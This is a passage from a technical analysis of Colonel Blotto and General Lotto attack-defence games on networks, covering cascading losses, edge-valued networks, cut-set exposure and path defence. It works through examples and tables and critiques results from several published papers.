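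The attacker strikes node i alone with probability Y/X, using a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 2w_iX/Φ. There are n nodes, so the probability of striking at all is nY/X, which is at most 1 because X ≥ nY. The average cost is Y/X times the sum of the w_iX/Φ, which comes to Y. If the defender has x_i on node i, a strike there succeeds with probability at least 1 − x_iΦ/(2w_iX). The expected damage is therefore at least

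- (Y/X) Σ w_i(1 − x_iΦ/(2w_iX)) = (Y/X)(Φ − (Φ/(2X)) Σ x_i).

The defender's total force averages X, so this expression averages at least (Y/X)(Φ − Φ/2) = ΦY/(2X). Neither player can do better than this figure if the other plays its strategy, so it is the equilibrium loss. (A node with w_i = 0 needs no defence, and the attacker has no reason to strike it.)

Double counting is harmless here because Φ overstates the damage only when linked nodes fall together, and this attacker never strikes two nodes at once. Each successful strike does exactly the stand-alone damage w_i, because no other node has already caused part of it. Φ therefore sums the damage from alternative events, only one of which can happen, and need not equal the damage from any single attack.

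Each node has the same distributions here as in the reweighted game of Ferdowsi and colleagues. Node i receives a share w_i/Φ of the defence, which is their weight g_i, and falls with probability Y/(2X). The attacker's strategy differs only in how it combines strikes on different nodes. This makes no difference to the attacker in the reweighted game, but when losses overlap, the attacker does better to keep those strikes separate. A strong defender can therefore use the reweighted allocation even when the weights count some damage twice, but the expected loss is ΦY/(2X), not the normalised Y/(2X).

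For a system worth 1 in total, the normalised figure can be too low by a factor of up to n. If capturing every node destroys the whole value, subadditivity implies that Φ is at least 1. No single capture can destroy more than the whole system, so Φ is at most n. Φ is 1 in the classic game and n in the weakest-link game, where the result agrees with Paarporn and Marden's theorem. The result also agrees with *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, in which Φ is 2 because each connection counts at both of its ends.

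### Four ways to link four nodes

Suppose four nodes are worth 1/4 each and the budgets are X = 10 and Y = 1. Since nY = 4 is less than X, the result is exact for any subadditive pattern of links.

| How the nodes are linked | Stand-alone losses | Φ | Expected loss | Largest share of the defence on one node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Hub that brings down three leaves | 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.0875 | 57% |
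| One-way chain | 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 40% |
| Any failure brings down all four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 25% |

In the second row, losing the hub also destroys the three leaves, but losing a leaf affects nothing else. In the chain, losing a node destroys every node after it.

The hub receives 57 per cent of the defence, because 1/1.75 is about 0.57, and each leaf receives 14 per cent. The attacker strikes the hub with probability 1/10 and each leaf with the same probability, and half of these strikes succeed. The defender therefore has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything and a 15 per cent chance of losing one leaf, so the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.15 × 1/4 = 0.0875.

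The chain has a higher expected loss than the hub because more of its nodes can cause serious damage if breached. In both cases, a breach of one node can destroy the whole system. The hub's defender can concentrate on that node, but in the chain the second and third nodes also need heavy protection.

The first and last rows have the same allocation, with an average of a quarter of the defence on each node, but the expected loss in the last row is four times as large. An observer who saw only the defender's allocation couldn't tell the two systems apart.

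Since the loss is proportional to Φ/X, a defender can offset links by raising its budget in proportion to Φ. With a hub, it would need a budget of 17.5 instead of 10 to bring the expected loss back to 0.05. Disconnecting one leaf from the hub would also lower the expected loss, from 0.0875 to 0.075, because the hub's stand-alone loss would fall to 3/4 and Φ to 1.5. The defender would need about 1.7 more units of force to achieve the same reduction without cutting the link.

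The attacker gains little by keeping its strikes apart. If each node fell independently with probability 0.05, the expected loss would be 0.0856 for the hub and 0.185 for the system in which any failure brings down all four nodes, compared with 0.0875 and 0.2 when no two nodes fall together. The differences are small because rare captures seldom coincide by chance. Separate strikes are needed for the exact payoff but not for most of the increase from 0.05 to 0.2.

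### Strong attackers

If X is less than nY, the probabilities of striking each node alone add up to more than 1, so the attacker's part of the proof fails. The defender's strategy still works, so ΦY/(2X) is an upper bound on the loss whenever L is subadditive. But the bound may be too high. If the attacker's budget in the last row of the table is 5 instead of 1, the bound is 1, whereas the weakest-link theorem gives an expected loss of 0.75.

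How soon the bound becomes too high depends on which losses overlap. The attacker loses nothing by striking two nodes together if their losses simply add up. In the hub example, the three leaves do not affect one another, so the attacker can strike either the hub or all three leaves together, each with probability Y/X, using the same distribution of force on each node as before. These probabilities sum to 2Y/X, which must be at most 1, so the formula remains exact as long as X ≥ 2Y. With budgets of 10 and 5, the expected loss is exactly 0.4375. If all four nodes are independent, the attacker can strike them all at once, and the condition becomes X ≥ Y. In the chain, the losses from every pair of nodes overlap, so this method still requires X ≥ 4Y.

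In general, if we can sort the nodes into k groups so that losses add up within each group, the formula is exact for X ≥ kY. A large network whose failures spread only locally might need just a few groups, so the formula would apply even to a fairly strong attacker.

### Hard budgets

The more serious limitation is that Lotto budgets hold only on average. If budgets are hard limits, a defender with X ≥ nY can put Y on every node and lose nothing, whatever the links. Shubik and Weber call this case "correct but trivial". But X ≥ nY is also the condition that makes the cascade result exact for every pattern of links.

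In the hub example, the attacker has an average budget of 1 but sometimes sends as much as 11.4 to the hub. The expected loss of 0.0875 applies to an attacker who can save resources over several periods and then use them all in one attack, but not to one who must use or lose one unit each period.

When X is below nY, hard budgets no longer make the defender completely safe, but the upper bound often still applies. The condition of Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic implies that the defender's draws can be arranged to total exactly X every time, provided that no node has more than half of Φ. The rest of the defender's argument depends only on the distribution of the draw at each node, so the expected loss is still at most ΦY/(2X) with hard budgets on both sides. If one node has more than half of Φ, as the hub does, its largest draw exceeds the whole defence budget and this strategy is impossible.

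### Losses that exceed the sum of their parts

Subadditivity fails in the example of the three missile sites. The damage is 1 if only site 1 is lost and 2 if only site 2 is lost. Losing both leaves only site 3, which is worth nothing by itself, so the joint damage is 4 rather than 3. For the earlier pair of cables, each with a stand-alone loss of zero, the formula would give an expected loss of zero.

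The attacker's part of the proof still works in these cases because it involves only one captured node at a time. So when X ≥ nY, the loss is at least ΦY/(2X), and the attacker may do better by striking a node together with its backup. A defender who guarded each node in proportion to its stand-alone loss would leave both cables unprotected.

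## The view that dense networks are easier to defend

In the cascade examples, each extra link raised the defender's expected loss. Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden argue nearly the opposite, that a network with more connections is easier to defend. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, the paper in which they make this argument, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025.

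The difference begins with what has value. In their Network General Lotto game, as in the earlier example of three nodes in a line, only the edges, the connections between pairs of nodes, have value. An edge survives only if the defender holds both of its ends, like a pipeline that needs a working pump at each end. The defender's payoff is the share of edges that survive. We write m for the number of edges and d_i for the degree of node i, the number of edges that meet there.

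In the Lotto game with equal budgets, the defender keeps exactly a quarter of the edges whether the network is a star, a ring of six nodes or a line of five. The layout can matter when neither side can randomise. Suppose each side has 6 units and the attacker wins ties. On a star, where every edge meets at one central node, the attacker can send all 6 units to the centre and destroy everything. On the ring, the attacker can be sure of destroying only two of the six edges, and on the line, only two of the four.

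### Bipartite networks

The star, the line and the six-node ring are all bipartite. This means that we can divide the nodes into two sides so that every edge runs from one side to the other. Trees and rectangular grids are also bipartite, but a triangle is not, and neither is any other network that contains a ring with an odd number of nodes. On every bipartite network, the defender's equilibrium payoff is

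- 1 − Y/X if X ≥ 2Y,
- X/(4Y) if X < 2Y.

This is the ordinary Lotto payoff against an attacker with twice the budget. If the defender has 10 units and the attacker has 2, the defender keeps 0.9 of the value when the nodes are unlinked and 0.8 when the value lies in the edges. Each edge is a weakest-link contest over its two ends, so it makes sense that the payoff is also the weakest-link payoff for two battlefields. This means a bipartite network with a thousand edges is no harder to defend than a single edge.

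When X ≥ 2Y, the defender draws one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and puts uXd_i/m on each node i, so the nodes receive force in proportion to their degrees and the total averages X. The attacker does nothing with probability 1 − 2Y/X. Otherwise it picks one of the two sides at random, draws its own u, and puts uXd_i/m on each node of that side.

For example, take a star with four outer nodes, where the defender has a budget of 10 and the attacker has a budget of 2. The defender puts between 0 and 10 units on the centre and a quarter of that amount on each outer node. The attacker does nothing 60 per cent of the time, attacks only the centre 20 per cent of the time, and attacks all four outer nodes at once the remaining 20 per cent. Half of these attacks succeed, and each success destroys every edge, so the defender loses the whole network with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses nothing.

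When X < 2Y, the attacker always strikes and draws its forces as if X were 2Y. The defender leaves the whole network empty with probability 1 − X/(2Y) and otherwise draws its forces as if its budget were 2Y.

The defender's half of the proof for X ≥ 2Y is the same as in the cascade result. Losing node i alone destroys d_i of the m edges, and an edge can be lost only once, so L is subadditive. Since Φ = 2, the bound ΦY/(2X) on the expected loss is Y/X.

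For the other half, each node comes under attack with probability Y/X. Every edge has one end on each side, so the two ends never come under attack together. An edge therefore survives with probability at most

- 1 − 2Y/X + (mY/X²)(x_i/d_i + x_j/d_j).

When we average over the edges, the degrees cancel and the total is at most 1 − 2Y/X + Y/X = 1 − Y/X.

The defender's half of the proof doesn't require the forces on different nodes to rise and fall together. On a bipartite network, the defender can put uXd_i/m on each node of one side and (1 − u)Xd_i/m on each node of the other. This always uses exactly X units, so the guarantee of 1 − Y/X also holds for a defender with a hard budget. By the earlier result on hard budgets, it holds on networks that aren't bipartite too, since no node can account for more than half of Φ.

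### What the bounds say about other networks

Since the defender's half of the proof never uses the two sides, the bipartite payoff is a lower bound for every network. Aghajan and colleagues also give an upper bound for any network with n nodes:

- 1 − nY/(2(n − 1)X) if X ≥ nY/(n − 1),
- (n − 1)X/(2nY) otherwise.

The attacker can enforce this limit by choosing one node at random to leave alone and attacking all the others, roughly in proportion to their degrees. It sends a little more to the neighbours of the spared node, because capturing them is the only way left to cut that node's edges.

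With two nodes, the upper and lower bounds are equal. As the number of nodes grows, the upper bound approaches the payoff for unlinked battlefields. With 100 nodes and budgets of 10 and 5, the defender keeps between 0.5 and 0.747 of the edges. So the bounds don't rule out that a well-connected network is almost as easy to defend as a set of unlinked nodes.

The authors conclude that bipartite networks are the hardest to defend and that "only the defender can benefit from adding edges to the network". They prove the second claim for edges added to a bipartite network, where the defender's payoff is already the lowest possible. The proof does not show whether adding edges helps the defender on other networks, or when the benefit is greater than zero.

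### Counting colours instead of edges

We can answer part of this by extending the attacker's strategy from two sides to several. Suppose we can colour the nodes with k colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. A bipartite network needs two colours and a triangle needs three. In a complete network, where an edge joins every pair of nodes, each node needs its own colour.

Losses add up within a colour class because no edge joins two of its nodes, so the colour classes are the kind of groups that made the cascade formula exact for X ≥ kY. The attacker strikes each class with probability Y/X, using the same forces as before, and otherwise does nothing.

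- If the network has a colouring with k colours and X ≥ kY, the defender's equilibrium payoff is exactly 1 − Y/X.

So extra edges make no difference against a weak enough attacker. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for any network that we can draw on a flat surface without crossing edges. An operator with at least four times the attacker's budget would gain nothing from a different layout of such a network. If no node has more than five neighbours, six colours are enough, however large the network.

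The threshold can be lower than the number of colours suggests. A ring of five nodes needs three colours, but it has five pairs of non-neighbouring nodes. If the attacker strikes each of these pairs with probability Y/(2X), every node again comes under attack with probability Y/X. This is possible whenever X ≥ 2.5Y.

Extra edges can help the defender only if they create rings with an odd number of nodes, because these rings prevent the attacker from covering every edge with two non-overlapping strikes. Suppose 100 nodes form two sides of 50, and every node has an edge to every node on the other side. This network has 2,500 of the 4,950 possible edges, but it is bipartite, so it has no such rings and has the same payoff as a star with 99 edges.

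### How much extra edges can help

Against a stronger attacker, extra edges can help, but we can show that the benefit is small. On any network, if X ≥ Y, the defender's payoff is at most

- 1 − Y/X + Y²/(3X²).

To enforce this limit, the attacker makes a separate random draw for each node. It leaves the node alone with probability 1 − Y/X and otherwise sends a random force. Let p_i be the chance that the defender holds node i. The attacker chooses its distribution so that the square of p_i increases in a straight line with x_i/d_i until it reaches 1:

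- p_i² = (1 − Y/X)² + (2mY(3X − 2Y)/(3X³)) × x_i/d_i.

These strikes use exactly Y on average. Since the draws are independent, the edge between i and j survives with probability p_i p_j, which is at most the average of p_i² and p_j². When we average this bound over all edges, the degrees cancel and the result is at most (1 − Y/X)² + Y(3X − 2Y)/(3X²), which simplifies to the limit above.

A complete network approaches this limit as it grows. In this network, the defender puts the same random amount on every node, so an attacker who wants to capture only some of the nodes has to spread its force unevenly. The table shows the defender's payoff with a budget of 10.

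| Network | Y = 1 | Y = 5 | Y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked nodes | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Any bipartite network | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Triangle | 0.900 | 0.528 | 0.278 |
| Very large complete network | 0.903 | 0.583 | 0.333 |

With Y = 5, having to hold both ends of each edge reduces the payoff from 0.75 to 0.5 on a bipartite network. Adding every possible edge to a very large network recovers only a third of that difference. With Y = 1, it recovers less than a tenth.

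The benefit is visible in the triangle, where capturing one node destroys two edges but capturing a second destroys only the one that remains. If the defender has 10 units and the attacker has 5, the defender puts the same random amount on all three nodes. This amount is uniform between 0 and 1.54 with probability 1/3, and uniform between 1.54 and 7.69 otherwise. Against this defense, an attack of a units on one node and b on another destroys at most 1/9 + 0.0722(a + b) of the edges on average, or 0.472 for an attacker with 5 units. The attacker can achieve this by sending a force uniform between 1.54 and 7.69 to a random node and, half the time, also a force uniform between 0 and 1.54 to a second node.

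An added edge can hurt the defender. Suppose the network consists of a triangle and two isolated nodes, and the operator connects the isolated nodes to each other. In equilibrium, both players divide their budgets between the triangle and the new edge in the same proportions, so the defender still has twice the attacker's force in each part. The defender keeps 0.528 of the triangle's three edges but only 0.5 of the new one, so its overall share falls from 0.528 to 0.521. The paper's statement about added edges is therefore true if the network starts out bipartite but false in general.

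All of these payoffs are shares of the edges. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget expects to lose 10 of the 100 edges in a ring of 100 nodes. If it connects every pair of nodes, it expects to lose between 478 and 495 of the 4,950 edges. The share lost is the same or slightly smaller, but the number lost is almost fifty times as large. The second network is therefore not easier to defend for an operator whose costs depend on the number of broken connections.

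### Fixed allocations

The case for dense networks looks stronger when the defender cannot randomise. Aghajan and colleagues consider a defender who chooses a fixed allocation and an attacker who sees it before responding. They ask how strong the attacker must be to destroy every edge.

On a bipartite network, the defender can save at least one edge only if Y ≤ X/2. One of the two sides always has at most half of the defence, so an attacker with more than X/2 can capture that whole side, which destroys every edge. On a complete network, the attacker must capture all but one node to destroy every edge, so a defender that divides its budget equally can save an edge as long as Y ≤ (n − 1)X/n. Every other network has a threshold between these two. With 100 nodes and X = 2, the threshold is Y = 1 on a bipartite network and Y = 1.98 on a complete one.

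Graph colouring also explains this pattern. If a network can be coloured with k colours, at least one colour class holds 1/k or more of the defence. The attacker can destroy every edge by capturing every other class, so any budget above (k − 1)X/k is enough.

In simulations on networks of 100 nodes with X = 2, the defender gave each node a fixed amount in proportion to its degree. These fixed allocations did much worse than the payoff that a randomising defender can guarantee. They did worst on the star, the ring and the line, improved on random networks as the chance of an edge between any two nodes increased, and did best on the complete network.

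On either a ring or a complete network of 100 nodes, the fixed allocation puts 0.02 on each node. An attacker with 0.5 can capture 24 nodes, since it must send slightly more than 0.02 to each. On the ring, it picks nodes that aren't neighbours and destroys 48 edges, which leaves the defender with 0.52 of the network. On the complete network, the captured nodes share edges with each other, so the defender keeps 0.576. Randomising would guarantee the defender at least 0.75 on both.

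For large networks and larger attacks, these fixed payoffs are close to 1 − 2Y/X on the ring and (1 − Y/X)² on the complete network when X ≥ 2Y. The complete network's advantage is then Y²/X². Under the same condition, extra edges can add at most a third of that for a defender who randomises. The simulations are therefore good evidence that density protects a defender with a predictable allocation, but they overstate its value to one who can randomise.

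### Why the attacker's best reply is hard to find

Even an attacker that can see every force in the network may be unable to work out the best attack. Suppose the defender has put one unit on every node and the attacker has slightly more than 40 units, enough to capture 40 nodes. To find out whether it can destroy every edge, the attacker must determine whether some set of 40 nodes touches every edge. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Finding the attack that destroys the most edges is at least as hard. Aghajan and colleagues identify the attacker's problem as budgeted maximum coverage, in which each item uses part of a budget and the aim is to cover as much as possible within it.

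The best attack is hard to find because neighbouring nodes share edges. A node with ten edges is a good target at first, but it may be worth nothing once the attacker has captured its neighbours, so the attacker can't simply rank the nodes and work down the list. The simulations used a greedy method that repeatedly picks the node that destroys the most additional edges for the resources spent. This method guarantees only about 39 per cent of the damage that the best attack would do, so the fixed allocations may be even weaker than they appear in the simulations.

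The equilibrium of the Lotto game avoids this problem on bipartite networks. Against a defender who randomises in proportion to degree, every unit of force does the same expected damage as long as the attacker avoids overlaps and doesn't send any node more than the defender's largest possible draw for it. The attacker can avoid overlaps by attacking only one side of the network, so it doesn't need to search for the best set of nodes.

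### What algorithms can compute

Most fast algorithms for Blotto games depend on payoffs that add up across battlefields. If they do, and forces come in whole units, a computer can find the best reply by going through the battlefields one at a time and tracking only how many units remain. In the edge game, it would also need to track which earlier nodes the attacker had captured, and the number of possible combinations can double with each node.

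The approximation method of Bichler and Ghosh needs additive payoffs for a related reason. It works only if the distribution of force at each battlefield alone determines the payoffs, but payoffs in the edge game also depend on how often the two ends of an edge fall together. The same paper shows that replacing divisible forces with whole units can be misleading. In one game with two battlefields, no matter how small the units are, the version with whole units has an equilibrium in which a player could gain a twelfth of the total value by using an amount between two units.

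Learning algorithms have the same restriction. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2025) studies players who repeatedly adjust their allocations and may observe only their own total result in each round. When two players have opposed interests, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The method is much faster than earlier ones, but it requires each player's loss to be a sum of separate terms, one for the amount sent to each battlefield. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) also assumes additive payoffs, and computes bounds for a game in which one player may send force to only one battlefield at a time.

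Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when payoffs are additive. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, show that computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when many players value the battlefields differently, even if each has only three units. The class PPAD includes finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game, and no fast algorithm is known for its hardest problems. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, prove that five players are enough for hardness if tied players share a battlefield equally. They also prove hardness for two players and two battlefields when one player's gain need not be the other's loss. These results do not apply to a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests, for whom the difficulty comes from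 the links.

In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025), players allocate their forces and then play a small game on each battlefield. The overall payoff is either the sum of the results or the result on the worst battlefield. When forces come in whole units, an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time for the sum. For the worst battlefield, this is possible if only the defender allocates forces, but an equilibrium may not exist if both sides do.

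The second objective resembles the weakest-link objective, but Afiouni and colleagues first average the result on each battlefield and then take the lowest average. A defender that holds each of two nodes half the time therefore scores 1/2, even if it never holds both at once.

An older method does account for which battlefields fall together. In *Colonel Blotto Games in Network Systems*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the payoff depend on measures of how well the whole network performs, such as whether it remains connected. Their algorithm evolves a manageable set of allocations for each side and finds a mixed equilibrium within these sets. They tested it in simulations of computer networks, connected vehicles, air transport and social networks. The method can handle payoffs with no known formula, but the sets may leave out an allocation that would do better, in which case the equilibrium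 it finds is not an equilibrium of the full game.

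## The view that redundancy decides the outcome

Many systems have spare parts, so losing one component does no harm while another can do its work. The harm from losing each part alone is therefore no guide to defending them, as with the earlier pair of cables. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, instead start from the combinations of nodes that an attacker must capture together.

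### Cut sets

The defender wants to keep a network connected, meaning that every surviving node can still reach every other. A cut set is a set of nodes whose loss splits the network into disconnected parts. It is minimal if no smaller set within it would also split the network.

Suppose a sensor is linked to two relays. The relays are linked to each other and to a gateway, which is linked to a control room. Losing the gateway cuts off the control room, and losing both relays cuts off the sensor. The minimal cut sets are therefore {gateway} and {relay 1, relay 2}.

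The attacker wins v_A by capturing every node of at least one minimal cut set, and the defender keeps v_D otherwise. The auction rule still decides each node, but there are no budgets limiting force. Each player gives up one unit of value for every unit of force it uses, whether or not it wins. If one side gives up more value per unit of force than the other, we can account for this by reducing that side's prize.

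The defender has a best-shot objective within each cut set, since holding any one node saves the set, and a weakest-link objective across the whole network, since it must save every cut set.

The sensor and the control room are in no minimal cut set, so neither player sends them any force. They are excluded because the definition depends only on whether the surviving nodes can reach one another. An operator who could do nothing without the control room needs a different objective.

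### The cost of each cut set

Kovenock and Roberson measure the defender's relative strength by

- α = v_D / (v_A Σ 1/n_j),

where n_j is the number of nodes in cut set j and the sum runs over all minimal cut sets. If no two of these sets share a node, the equilibrium payoffs are unique:

- if α ≥ 1, the defender gets v_D(1 − 1/α) and the attacker gets 0;
- if α < 1, the defender gets 0 and the attacker gets v_A(1 − α).

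We call the sum Σ 1/n_j the network's exposure, E. When α ≥ 1, the defender's payoff is v_D − v_A·E, so each cut set lowers it by v_A/n_j.

In the sensor network, E = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. If v_D = 3 and v_A = 1, then α = 2 and the defender gets 1.5. One way for the defender to achieve this is to draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, put u on the gateway, and put u/2 on one relay picked at random. (The formula that Kovenock and Roberson print for the defender's joint distribution gives impossible probabilities in this case, but this strategy produces the payoffs they state.)

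The attacker does nothing half the time. With probability 1/3, it sends the gateway a force uniform between 0 and 1. With probability 1/6, it sends each relay the same force, uniform between 0 and 1/2. Half of the attacks succeed, so the network stays connected three-quarters of the time. That is worth 2.25 to the defender, who spends 0.75 on average. The attacker wins a quarter of the time and spends 0.25 on average, so it gains nothing overall.

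If the operator installs a second gateway linked to the first gateway, both relays and the control room, the minimal cut sets become the pair of relays and the pair of gateways. Exposure falls to 1, α rises to 3 and the defender's payoff rises to 2. The network stays connected five-sixths of the time, and the defender's average spending falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

Further spares quickly become less useful. Adding a node to a cut set of n nodes reduces E by 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first spare, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the operator had added a third relay instead of a second gateway, the defender's payoff would have risen only from 1.5 to about 1.67.

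A weak defender may gain nothing from a second gateway. If v_D is only 1, α is 2/3 in the original network. The attacker always strikes and gets 1/3, while the defender leaves the network unguarded a third of the time and gets 0. A second gateway would raise α to 1 and reduce the attacker's payoff to 0, but the defender would still get 0 and so would have no reason to pay for it.

### Why the attacker strikes one cut set at a time

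In every equilibrium with disjoint cut sets, the attacker strikes at most one of them, and the defender guards at most one node in each. As in the weakest-link game, the defender's forces rise and fall together, so a second strike doesn't raise the attacker's chance of success. In the sensor network, a force of 0.5 on the gateway succeeds exactly when u is below 0.5, as does a force of 0.25 on each relay.

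The same reasoning applies to the defender. Because the attacker sends equal forces to the two relays, a defender with 0.3 on one and 0.2 on the other saves the pair only when the attacking force on each relay is at most 0.3, so the 0.2 is wasted.

These examples concern one pair of strategies, but the pattern holds in all equilibria. The players have the same incentives as in a constant-sum game. Their payoffs don't sum to a constant, because both use up resources, but one player's spending doesn't affect what the other can gain by changing its own strategy. So any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy of the other. An attacker who sometimes struck two cut sets would waste force against the defender described above, so that can't be an equilibrium strategy.

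Kovenock and Roberson describe the defender as protecting a random spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the nodes without forming a loop. In the sensor network, a guarded gateway and one guarded relay are enough to keep a route open from the sensor to the control room.

### The same networks with budgets

We can carry these results over to the General Lotto game. If the system is worth 1, the defender's equilibrium payoff is

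- 1 − EY/(2X) if X ≥ EY,
- X/(2EY) if X < EY.

This is the ordinary Lotto payoff against an attacker with E times the budget. If every node is a cut set by itself, E = n and the formula becomes the weakest-link theorem. The strategies are the same as before, except that the players scale their forces to fit their budgets. The argument for paths below proves the first case.

For the two cables, E is 1/2, so the expected loss is Y/(4X). With budgets of 10 and 5, this is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for a single cable. If accidents cut each cable independently with probability 1/4, a spare would reduce the risk to 1/16. A spare helps less against an attacker, because an attacker can strike both cables at once.

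The formula also shows how much of the expected loss is left out when only stand-alone losses are counted. In the sensor network, only the gateway has a stand-alone loss, so Φ is 1. With budgets of 10 and 1, ΦY/(2X) is 0.05, but the expected loss is 0.075. The other 0.025 comes from the relays.

### What density does here

Networks rank differently in the connectivity game than in the edge game. With budgets of 10 and 1, a defender in the edge game loses a tenth of the value on any bipartite network, including a star and a line. In the connectivity game, a star has only one minimal cut set, its centre, however many outer nodes it has, so the expected loss is 0.05. A line of five nodes has three minimal cut sets, each a single node, so the expected loss is 0.15.

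A complete network has no cut sets because the surviving nodes always have direct links to each other, so its defender needs no force and loses nothing. In the edge game, however, the same layout barely reduces the share lost to an attacker this weak.

Adding a link between existing nodes never helps the attacker in the connectivity game, since any set that splits the denser network would also have split the original. But adding a node can hurt the defender. If the operator of a complete network connects a new customer by a single link, the node that customer is linked to becomes a cut set and E rises from 0 to 1. If the attacker cuts off that customer, the defender loses all of v_D, just as if the network had been split in half.

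So the two models give different results on density because they measure damage differently. Extra links are much more valuable to an operator who needs the surviving nodes to stay connected than to one who loses value with every broken link.

### Series and parallel groups

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson 2017; published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2018) replaces the graph with separate groups of targets. The defender must save every group. Some are weakest-link groups, like components in series, and others are best-shot groups, like components in parallel. A weakest-link group of n_j targets adds n_j to the exposure, while a best-shot group adds 1/n_j. The payoffs have the same form as in the connectivity game.

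Their illustration has five groups in a row, of which three are weakest-link pairs and two are best-shot groups of five, so E = 6 + 2/5 = 6.4. The defender gets a positive payoff only if v_D is more than 6.4 times v_A. The six targets in series contribute 6 of the 6.4, although there are ten targets in parallel. Adding a spare for one of the six would reduce E by 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 that the two parallel groups contribute together.

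### Defending a path

An operator may only need a message to get from one sender to one receiver, rather than the whole network to stay connected. In this path-defence problem, the defender must hold every node on at least one path between them, and the attacker must break every such path.

Kovenock and Roberson point out that their results also cover a defender who needs to save only one group, because we can swap the roles of the players. If the paths share no nodes and path j has m_j nodes, swapping the roles gives an exposure of

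- E = 1 / Σ(1/m_j).

Paarporn and Marden illustrate path defence with three paths of four nodes each. If the paths share no nodes, E is 1/(3/4) = 4/3, compared with 4 for a single path. With v_D = 3 and v_A = 1, the defender gets 0 with one path, 1 with two and about 1.67 with three.

Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden studied weakest-link objectives in games with budgets in *A Weakest-link Extension Theorem for General Lotto Games* (2023). The three followed it in 2024 with *Extension Theorems for General Lotto Games With Applications to Network Security*, which, according to Paarporn and Marden, uses the weakest-link and best-shot games as building blocks to solve a large family of attack and defence problems with combined objectives, such as path defence.

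When parts of a network are in series or in parallel, we can find E by treating each node as a resistor with resistance 1. Exposures in series add up. For parts in parallel, we add the reciprocals of their exposures and take the reciprocal of the total. The table applies this rule with budgets of 10 and 1.

| What the defender must hold | E | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A single node | 1 | 0.05 |
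| Either of two nodes | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| One path of four nodes | 4 | 0.2 |
| One of three separate four-node paths | 4/3 | 0.067 |
| One of three three-node paths, plus a node they all share | 2 | 0.1 |

The last network has 10 nodes and the one above it has 12. Sharing a node gives the defender fewer places to protect but raises the expected loss by half, because the attacker can block all three paths at the shared node.

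We derive this rule here, along with a more general one that covers any layout. Suppose one unit of traffic flows from the source to the destination, and f_i is the amount that passes through node i. E is the smallest possible sum of the f_i² over all such flows.

The defender picks a path at random so that node i lies on it with probability f_i. It then draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and puts (2X/E)f_i·u on each node of the path. The defender's average total is (X/E)Σf_i², which equals X. An attacking force y_i breaks the path at node i with probability at most f_i × y_iE/(2Xf_i), which is y_iE/(2X). An attacker with total budget Y therefore succeeds with probability at most EY/(2X).

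The attacker can treat f_i as the length of node i. Every path that carries traffic then has length E, and no path is shorter, since otherwise moving some traffic to the shorter path would reduce the sum of squares. The attacker picks a random distance between 0 and E and strikes every node that covers that distance, measured along the shortest route from the source. These nodes block every path, and node i is among them with probability at most f_i/E.

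The attacker sends each of them (2X/E)f_i times a common random number between 0 and 1. Such a strike uses a force of at most X/E on average, so the attacker can launch one with probability EY/X, provided that X ≥ EY. A defending force x_i stops a strike with probability at most x_i/(2X), so the defender's whole budget stops at most half of these strikes. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at least EY/(2X), which matches the defender's guarantee.

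### Overlapping cut sets

The sum Σ 1/n_j can greatly overstate exposure when cut sets share nodes. For example, an attacker can block three separate paths of four nodes each by taking any one node from each path, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal cut sets of three nodes. The sum is 64/3, or about 21.3, but the true exposure is only 4/3 because many of these cut sets share nodes.

Kovenock and Roberson analyse two examples with overlapping cut sets, but both of their solutions contain errors. In one network, the minimal cut sets are {2, 3}, {2, 4, 6}, {5} and {7}. The defender must hold nodes 5 and 7, and either node 2, or node 3 and at least one of nodes 4 and 6. They give an exposure of 8/3, but the resistor rule gives 13/5. Nodes 4 and 6 in parallel have an exposure of 1/2, which rises to 3/2 with node 3 in series. Putting this in parallel with node 2 gives 3/5, and nodes 5 and 7 add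 2. In their solution, the defender guards node 2 with probability 2/3. Guarding it with probability 3/5, and adjusting the forces to match, limits the attacker just as well with less force on average.

The other example is a ring of n nodes, where losing any two nodes that aren't neighbours splits the network. Kovenock and Roberson give an exposure of n/2, which is 2 for a ring of four. But the minimal cut sets of that ring are the two pairs of opposite nodes. These pairs don't overlap, so the original theorem applies and gives an exposure of 1. With v_D = 3 and v_A = 1, the defender gets 2, whereas an exposure of 2 would give the defender 1.

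The mistake also affects larger rings. In their solution, the attacker always strikes two nodes that are two steps apart, and the defender puts the same force on every node. The defender could leave two neighbouring nodes empty without losing more often, because every attacked pair would still include a guarded node. This would save the force on those two nodes, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

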